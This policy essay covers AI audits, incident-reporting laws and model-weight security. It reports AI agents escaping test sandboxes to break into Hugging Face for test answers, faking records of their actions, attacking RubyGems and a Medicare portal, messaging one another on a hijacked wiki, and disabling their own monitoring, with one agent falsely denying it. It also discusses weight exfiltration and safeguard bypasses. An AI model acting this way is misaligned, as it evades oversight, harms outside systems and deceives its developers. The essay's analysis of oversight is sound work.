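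Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. This is a modest change. If plants' emissions followed a bell curve, it would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile of emissions. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator.

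The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Chimney emissions are also easier to measure than AI risk. A technician can check whether an auditor lied by putting a probe in the chimney, but two honest experts can disagree about the same evidence on a model. AI assessors are therefore more likely to accept a narrow task or soften their wording than to invent a number, and those problems are harder to detect.

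AI audits share the main defect of the old Gujarat system, because the company chooses its assessor and can decline to use it again. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, though on grounds such as security and conflicts of interest. The central fund is the easiest of the four changes to copy. Developers could pay a levy into it, and someone else would choose how to spend it. A government body such as CAISI could repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be harder because there are so few qualified groups and each has its own speciality. Accurate reports would probably change less at AI companies than they did in Gujarat, where a regulator could punish plants for exceeding a legal limit.

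### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that there are too few assessors. METR alone appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, and Gyges says it has too few staff to be a real check even on Anthropic. The planned $2 billion from Anthropic and Accenture will help, and it is a large sum for a field in which a team of six is notable. But it will mostly expand the part of the field that Anthropic pays. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

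There is also no agreed standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She thinks assessors should for now act more like scientists than auditors, investigating open questions and publishing as much evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works, and outside experts could tell which assessors are good and which are just friendly to the companies.

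This account is persuasive about the third job but is less of an objection to the second, because an auditor does not need a science of AI risk to establish whether a company ran a test on the date it promised. Transluce will describe its access and restrictions using AEF-1, an existing standard for assessors' working conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

Companies worry about leaks, since an assessor who works for two rivals could carry secrets between them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. OpenAI makes assessors work on OpenAI devices. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks, but an assessor who can discuss a finding with only a few colleagues is more likely to make a mistake that nobody catches.

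The hardest objection to answer is that an audit gives false assurance. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have legal authority over the bank, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that the comparison could be used to avoid real oversight. METR's published criticism shows that it does not simply approve whatever it reviews. It also discloses the terms of each review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for example, explains that Anthropic could have vetoed the review and that the reviewers had seen nothing beyond Anthropic's internal risk report. Careful readers will take those terms into account, but a busy legislator may remember only that an independent group agreed the risk was low.

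### Why Illinois has an audit duty and California does not

The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. An early draft of SB 53 had the same requirement, but only for large developers and only from 2030, a delay that implied there were too few auditors. Legislators removed the requirement shortly before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act also originally required an annual audit, but amendments removed it.

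Politics probably explains both cuts. Sponsors wanted a law that their governor would sign, and audits were easy to oppose because they cost more than publishing a document, they let outsiders see trade secrets, and opponents could fairly say that nobody knew how to do them. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues had described independent verification favorably, but SB 53 kept only the requirement that companies describe how they use outside assessors.

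Illinois may have reached a different result because it acted later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), one of the first public reviews of its kind, came out a month after Newsom signed SB 53. By the spring of 2026, four of the largest developers had given METR access to their internal models, and it had become harder to argue that outside review was impossible.

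Illinois, like California, lets companies write their own frameworks, so its audits are better suited to catching broken commitments than weak ones. A common evasion is to claim to follow a framework and hope that nobody checks. This will be riskier in Illinois than in California, because a developer must expect an auditor to ask for its records. How thoroughly the auditor checks will depend on who chooses and pays it, and a state that lets the developer do both will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

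## Reporting incidents to regulators

An auditor may not arrive until months after something goes wrong, but if a model attacks another company's computers, officials and the victim need to know within days. Several governments have written rules that require developers to tell them. For these rules to work, someone has to detect the event, recognise that the law covers it and report it on time. Officials then have to investigate it and share what they learn with others who could face the same problem.

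### What developers must report, and how soon

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for an event that developers must report. The text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
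3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI. Under all three laws, a developer does not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model until somebody is hurt.

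The term "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

| Rule | Event | Time limit | The clock starts when the developer |
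|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
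| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | learns that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | learns that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | learns that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | learns that its model was involved |

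Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets no number of days for reporting incidents. It requires developers to report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The fixed deadlines for frontier models come from the Code, which is voluntary, so a developer that has not signed it has none. News reports often attribute these deadlines to the wrong text. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that Article 55 gives developers 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents.

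California and New York differ in when the reporting period starts as well as in its length, which is 15 days in California and three in New York. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described California's rule as applying only once an incident had definitively taken place. The statute's word, "discovering", is slightly less strict than that, but California has no equivalent of the reasonable-belief clause in the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting*. If a company has good reason to suspect an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March, its report would be due by 4 March in New York and by 4 April in California.

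### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

In July 2026, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure its models' full hacking ability. During the test, the models left their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Nobody was injured, and the known financial damage was small.

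| Rule | Did it require a report? |
|---|---|
| SB 53, stolen or altered weights | No, because nobody was injured |
| SB 53, catastrophic harm | No, because the damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| SB 53, loss of control | No, because nobody was injured |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | Disputed |
| RAISE | Not in force; its definition would raise the same dispute |
| EU AI Act, without the Code | Disputed, because the harm was limited and the main model was unreleased |
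| EU Code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| US federal law | No, because no federal law requires such reports |

In California, the reporting duty therefore depends entirely on whether the models deceived OpenAI. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the incident met each element of the definition. The models had got around restrictions and used stolen information, but they may simply have tried every available way to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. They thought the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest to meet, because the incident did little damage and was far from causing mass injury.

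The case for reporting is stronger than they acknowledged. In August, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked records of their own actions, which is deception in the ordinary sense. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, if the damage is large enough. OpenAI's models had just done both on a small scale, and OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". An official could reasonably conclude that a similar incident causing a billion dollars in damage had become more likely.

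But if OpenAI discovered the incident no later than 21 July, its 15 days to report ended by 5 August, three weeks before METR and Redwood published the evidence of deception. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate an incident to know whether it must report it, when the purpose of the report is to start an investigation. The state would also need to know that at least one of the models exceeded the law's compute threshold.

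OpenAI reported the breach to the European Commission's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. Küsters counters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market and that the reporting duty relates to market access. But GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, came out on 9 July and was already on sale when the breach became public. Küsters's argument would be much harder to answer if the prototype had acted alone. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should extend the Act to models still in testing.

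It is unclear what American officials learned and from whom. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face itself had reported the attack to law enforcement.

### Incidents that came to light late

The Hugging Face incident was unusually easy to detect because the company noticed the intruders. In two earlier cases, outside researchers identified OpenAI's agents before OpenAI said anything publicly.

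The agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring and written roughly 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that OpenAI's monitoring did not catch this and that the company's leadership knew about it weeks before confirming it on 5 September. Nobody stole anything, and no measurable harm has been shown. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web responded in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU's Code, but conceded that a wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the Code's categories well.

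Sources disagree even on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU. Fortune and The Next Web wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report, but not when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days after Fortune's article, stated that OpenAI had not reported it. The first account is more convincing because a named spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the report. But reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

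In the second, more disruptive case, someone flooded RubyGems, a site where programmers share code written in the Ruby language, with malicious files on 12 May. RubyGems suspended new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Four months passed before outside researchers linked the attack to OpenAI. The company then confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they were only trying to reach the internet for "harmless tasks". It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

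A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. If the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting it passed no later than 17 September, since The Brussels Times had reported the confirmation on the 12th. Euractiv's article came out on the 18th. OpenAI may have judged that the attack was not serious enough to report. That would be a narrow reading of the duty, because the incident shut a public service to new users for four days. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly in general.

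Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, considers two explanations for OpenAI's silence: it could not find the attack in its own logs even after the other incidents, or it knew and did not tell RubyGems. The law treats these cases very differently because the reporting deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident. A company that knows and stays silent may be breaking the deadline, but no deadline applies to a company that never looks. This rule is fair to a careful company but rewards poor monitoring.

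In the clearest case of delay, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A shorter reporting deadline in California might not have helped, because SB 53, RAISE and the EU's Code have developers report to officials in California, New York and Europe, not to the organisation that a model attacked.

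Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment. The lack of concealment makes the incidents less alarming, but it also puts them outside SB 53 more clearly than the Hugging Face breach, because a model that openly attacks an outside system has not deceived its developer. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, so the publicity may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests.

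Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This incident comes closer to California's deception category than anything else on the public record, but OpenAI could still argue that it did not demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe.

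These disclosures cannot show how common such incidents are. OpenAI has published the longest list, perhaps because it searched harder than its rivals, ran more agents, or had worse controls. A company that has published no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

### What officials can do with a report

California requires very little in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Public reports could be useful, since members of the public identified the agents behind the wiki and RubyGems incidents. The law's reporting section gives the office no power to demand computer logs or question staff.

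Arnold and Llerena list what an investigator would want to know about the Hugging Face breach: how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions made the models more likely to cheat, how long OpenAI took to notice, how soon it warned those affected, and whether anything similar had happened before. A company could comply fully with SB 53 without answering any of these questions. The public has many of the answers only because OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood investigate.

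The AI Office has stronger powers. It can request information, and since August the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. According to Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent requests to both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The companies' answers are not public.

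Lessons from reported incidents spread slowly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 1 January 2027, and New York's first summary is due a year later. There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to help an engineer fix a similar flaw would probably reveal which company had it. California can pass individual reports to the federal government, though it must first consider trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena want more sharing with federal agencies, and note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to exchange such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

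### Proposed repairs

Newsom asked for changes to SB 53 less than nine months after it took effect. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, directed a state agency to recommend a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. Newsom also asked whether independent organisations should verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order did not mention near misses, powers to investigate incidents or protection for people who report them.

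The resulting recommendations came out in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting, state safety standards and the authority to order a shutdown. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills that draw on the recommendations, and that Newsom plans another order to let agencies prepare before any bill passes. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. The 2025 definition remains in force until the Legislature acts.

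Arnold and Llerena would go further than the order by requiring reports of stolen weights and loss of control even if no harm follows. Deception would be enough to require a report, but would no longer be necessary. The duty would also cover information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. An agency would refine the list as it learned which events matter.

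"Unexpected" is still a matter of opinion, and a company eager to avoid reporting could claim that it had expected almost anything. A legislature could instead choose triggers that an engineer can check in a log. Developers might have to report whenever a model

- reaches a network that its developer meant to keep it off,
- uses a password or account that nobody gave it, or
- switches off or alters the monitoring of its own actions.

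Nobody would have to judge the model's intent or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach would qualify at once. Anthropic's four incidents would also qualify if the rule counted access through a misconfigured connection as access to a network the developer meant to keep the model off. The wiki incident might not qualify if OpenAI had allowed its agents to use the internet, so the list would also need to cover agents that write to other people's sites without permission.

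The same triggers would also cover near misses. An agent that leaves its test environment and gets caught a minute later harms nobody, but the flaw it used may exist at other companies. SB 53 doesn't require a company to report such an escape unless it also involves deception and increased catastrophic risk.

Wider reporting duties need some protection for developers that comply. A developer that reports promptly invites questions from regulators and possibly a lawsuit, as OpenAI has found over Hugging Face, while a rival that stays silent looks safer. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some reports. They also warn that if a reporting duty depends on a company's risk assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for those, the company has a reason to do fewer of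 them. Companies have a similar reason to monitor less if the reporting deadline runs from when they learn of an incident, so a law with such a deadline should also require them to keep and search logs of what their agents do.

### Whether regulators would drown in reports

The main practical objection to wider reporting triggers is that they could produce too many reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and in one task out of 100,000 an agent tries a password that nobody gave it. That company alone would have to file 100 reports a day. A small state office could not read them all properly, and a serious one might sit unread for weeks.

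From May 2018, European data protection law required organisations to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours, the same limit that New York has chosen for AI. By September, Britain's data protection regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that roughly a third of the calls came from organisations whose breach turned out not to need a report. He put this down partly to caution, since organisations feared fines for failing to report.

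Arnold and Llerena would manage the volume by separating urgent events from routine ones. Developers would report a few events immediately, and could send a simple notice first and the details later if writing a full report would distract staff from containing the problem. Routine events would go into periodic reports. Counts of blocked escapes and stolen passwords could go in the summaries of risk from internal use that SB 53 already requires. If developers had to report within days only when an agent got into somebody else's system or disabled monitoring, the 100 daily reports in the example might fall to a handful a year.

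This answers the objection for officials, but not entirely for companies, which would have to build the monitoring needed to count such events. OpenAI's monitoring already uses about a fifth as much computing as the models it monitors. But the largest developers need much of that monitoring anyway to keep control of their agents, and a lighter duty would limit the burden on smaller developers.

### Evidence from aviation and data breaches

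In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the programme in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot files within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. According to NASA's programme briefings, the number of reports grew from about 400 a month in the early years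 to more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. NASA can manage this volume because its analysts screen reports for urgent hazards and examine only some in full.

This is good evidence that people will report near misses when doing so is safe for them, but much weaker evidence that reporting prevents crashes. Flying became safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and nobody ran the programme in only some regions for comparison. NASA also cautions against using the number of voluntary reports to measure how often a problem occurs. A similar system for AI would suit individual engineers better than companies, because waiving a company's penalties could excuse carelessness that endangers other people.

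Data-breach laws require an organisation that loses personal data to notify the people affected. American states adopted them at different times, which allows a proper comparison. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states followed within a few years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare identity theft before and after each state's law, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

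That is one of the few estimates of how much a disclosure duty reduces harm, rather than how many reports it produces. The effect is modest and depends on the data used. An earlier version of the study, covering 2002 to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. People who receive a warning may check their accounts and complain more, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

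These laws probably work in two ways. Companies spend more on security to avoid having to send their customers an embarrassing letter, and customers who get the letter can watch their accounts or block new credit in their name. Confidential reports to a state office put little of that pressure on companies and give victims no warning. Requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their models enter without permission would be closer to the laws Romanosky and colleagues studied. With that requirement, and logs good enough to make it work, RubyGems could have learned in May whose agents were attacking it, and the Australian government could have secured its portal in June.

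## Protecting model weights and restricting access to the strongest models

A developer can't get a stolen model back, even if it reports the theft promptly. Whoever has the weights can copy them, run them on rented chips and train the copy to answer requests that the original would refuse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the result widely. Some safeguards would already be missing, because the classifiers that screen conversations are separate from the model and stay on the developer's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers toward caution. Safety frameworks, tests before release and audits all depend on the developer controlling the model, so one theft can defeat them all.

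### RAND's five levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. It ranks a developer's security by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Strong passwords with a second login step; prompt software updates |
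| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Encrypted storage; work only on devices that the company manages |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Few copies of the weights, all on central servers; two people must approve access |
| SL4 | The best hacking organisations, mostly state agencies, in their routine operations | Encryption of the weights even while chips use them; tight limits on data leaving the building |
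| SL5 | The same organisations when the theft is a top priority | Networks cut off from the internet; hardware that runs the model but never releases the weights |

The steps between levels are large. Nevo and colleagues describe the level 3 attacker as about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the level 5 attacker as a thousand experts with several years and up to $1 billion. No level guarantees safety. According to the summary of the scale in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), even a developer at level 5 could only "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations.

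Limits on outgoing data work because the weights are so large. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying it would take 23 days, giving the developer that long to notice. But a server that answers customers must send out some data, so a thief who controlled it could hide pieces of the weights in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking whether the model would really have produced those answers, with the aim of stretching a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

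A company at Level 5 would operate more like an intelligence agency than an ordinary software company. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on government specifications for secure intelligence facilities and for rooms that block stray radio signals. The think tank IFP published a proposal for a national sprint to reach this level, which implies doubt that companies will get there alone. There are few public estimates of the cost, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

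Slower development may deter companies from improving security more than the expense does. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both OpenAI and Anthropic, says better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and limiting what employees can see. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of models. If they slowed a company's research by 10 per cent, it would lose about five weeks of progress a year relative to a rival that didn't adopt them.

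### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with security assessments of the companies. Rosen told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

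The complaint about precision is fair, but Anthropic's own description of its security supports nearly the same conclusion. Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 protections to its strongest models. These are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote from an earlier version of the policy also cover ordinary employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of unknown flaws, out of scope. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so a company that excludes the most capable ones plausibly falls just short of it. Anthropic added that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

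Anthropic's risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, and a list of the only programs allowed to run. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. Outsiders therefore know that a two-person rule exists but not whether it has exceptions. They know even less about some other companies, which have made no public commitments on security.

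### What the rules require

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum security level, so a developer could comply with this requirement by accurately describing level 1 security.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk and the infrastructure they run on. The Code of Practice makes this more specific by requiring signatories to state which attackers their defences are meant to stop. The list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The first two groups set a minimum close to RAND's level 3. A company that has publicly warned about Chinese spies would find it hard to justify leaving states off its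 list.

Company frameworks tie security to what a model can do, since a weak model is hardly worth stealing. In an earlier policy, Anthropic said it expected that models able to speed up AI research dramatically would need protection against "model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". The current version recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for these models and for models that could design new biological weapons, but only as a standard for the whole industry. For the models that could speed up research, Anthropic's own plan includes "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious projects to find defences against the best-funded attackers.

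A research project is not yet a defence, and Anthropic may soon need one, judging by its doubts in February about how far its models could automate research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The argument for a legal duty is unusually good here, because a company that slows its research to protect its weights bears all of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone the theft would have harmed. Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, reads the company's stock market filing as suggesting that profit will also shape its decisions about such dangers.

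### Known breaches

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because skilled spies leave few traces and a company that discovers a theft has no general duty to tell the public.

The breaches that companies disclosed in 2026 involved the use of models, not theft of weights. In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected partners. The key gave access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic says it cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody reached the weights or customers' data.

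In another failure, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for outside contractors who rated the models' answers. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by their employers, had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious matter in the August report. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped them from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

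Both failures went through suppliers. A company can guard its main product carefully and still leave a less protected route to the same model.

### Copying a model by questioning it

Securing a model's weights does not stop rivals from copying some of its abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on answers they obtain from it as customers.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting its models' capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based companies had extracted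 capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

Anthropic's figures show why this is hard to stop. They work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic also treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack, provided they bring a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. If it had blocked 99.9 per cent of those 16 million exchanges, 16,000 would still have got through. (A transcript can contain several exchanges, so the comparison is rough.)

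Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. According to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), attackers seek a model's reasoning as well as its outputs. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of the reasoning, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases much of the text the main model writes between its actions. Models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. The company calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

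Even good defences against distillation cover only the access that the developer sells directly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that a rival can buy conversations from third parties who obtained them legitimately. Anthropic also expects progress against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive, which would increase the need for better security.

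### Releasing a model to a chosen few

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies so they could find and fix flaws in critical software first. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, judged the restriction justified in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

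By June Anthropic had a successor, which it offered in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 was released to the public with broader filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 remained limited to invited users. This allows a wider release, but it relies on the filters to prevent misuse that Anthropic had previously tried to prevent by withholding the model.

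The US government decided that they might not be enough. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. It required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to it. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees without US citizenship. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

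The government did not publish the directive, so its grounds are known mainly from Anthropic. The company said officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some hacking tasks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. It warned that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

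Anthropic was probably right, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. UK AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every model it has tested, so a rule that suspended any model with a known bypass would suspend all of them. Nationality was also a poor test of danger. The directive barred a Canadian hospital's security team, and it would have allowed access to an American criminal if Anthropic had been able to tell which customers were American.

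The Commerce Department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### Whether defenders gained time

Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public could buy a model from the same line. They probably had longer before attackers could get an equally strong model without filters. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes GLM 5.3, which anyone could use by August, as equal in capability to Mythos 5. If that one blogger's opinion is right, the lead over unrestricted models lasted at most about four months.

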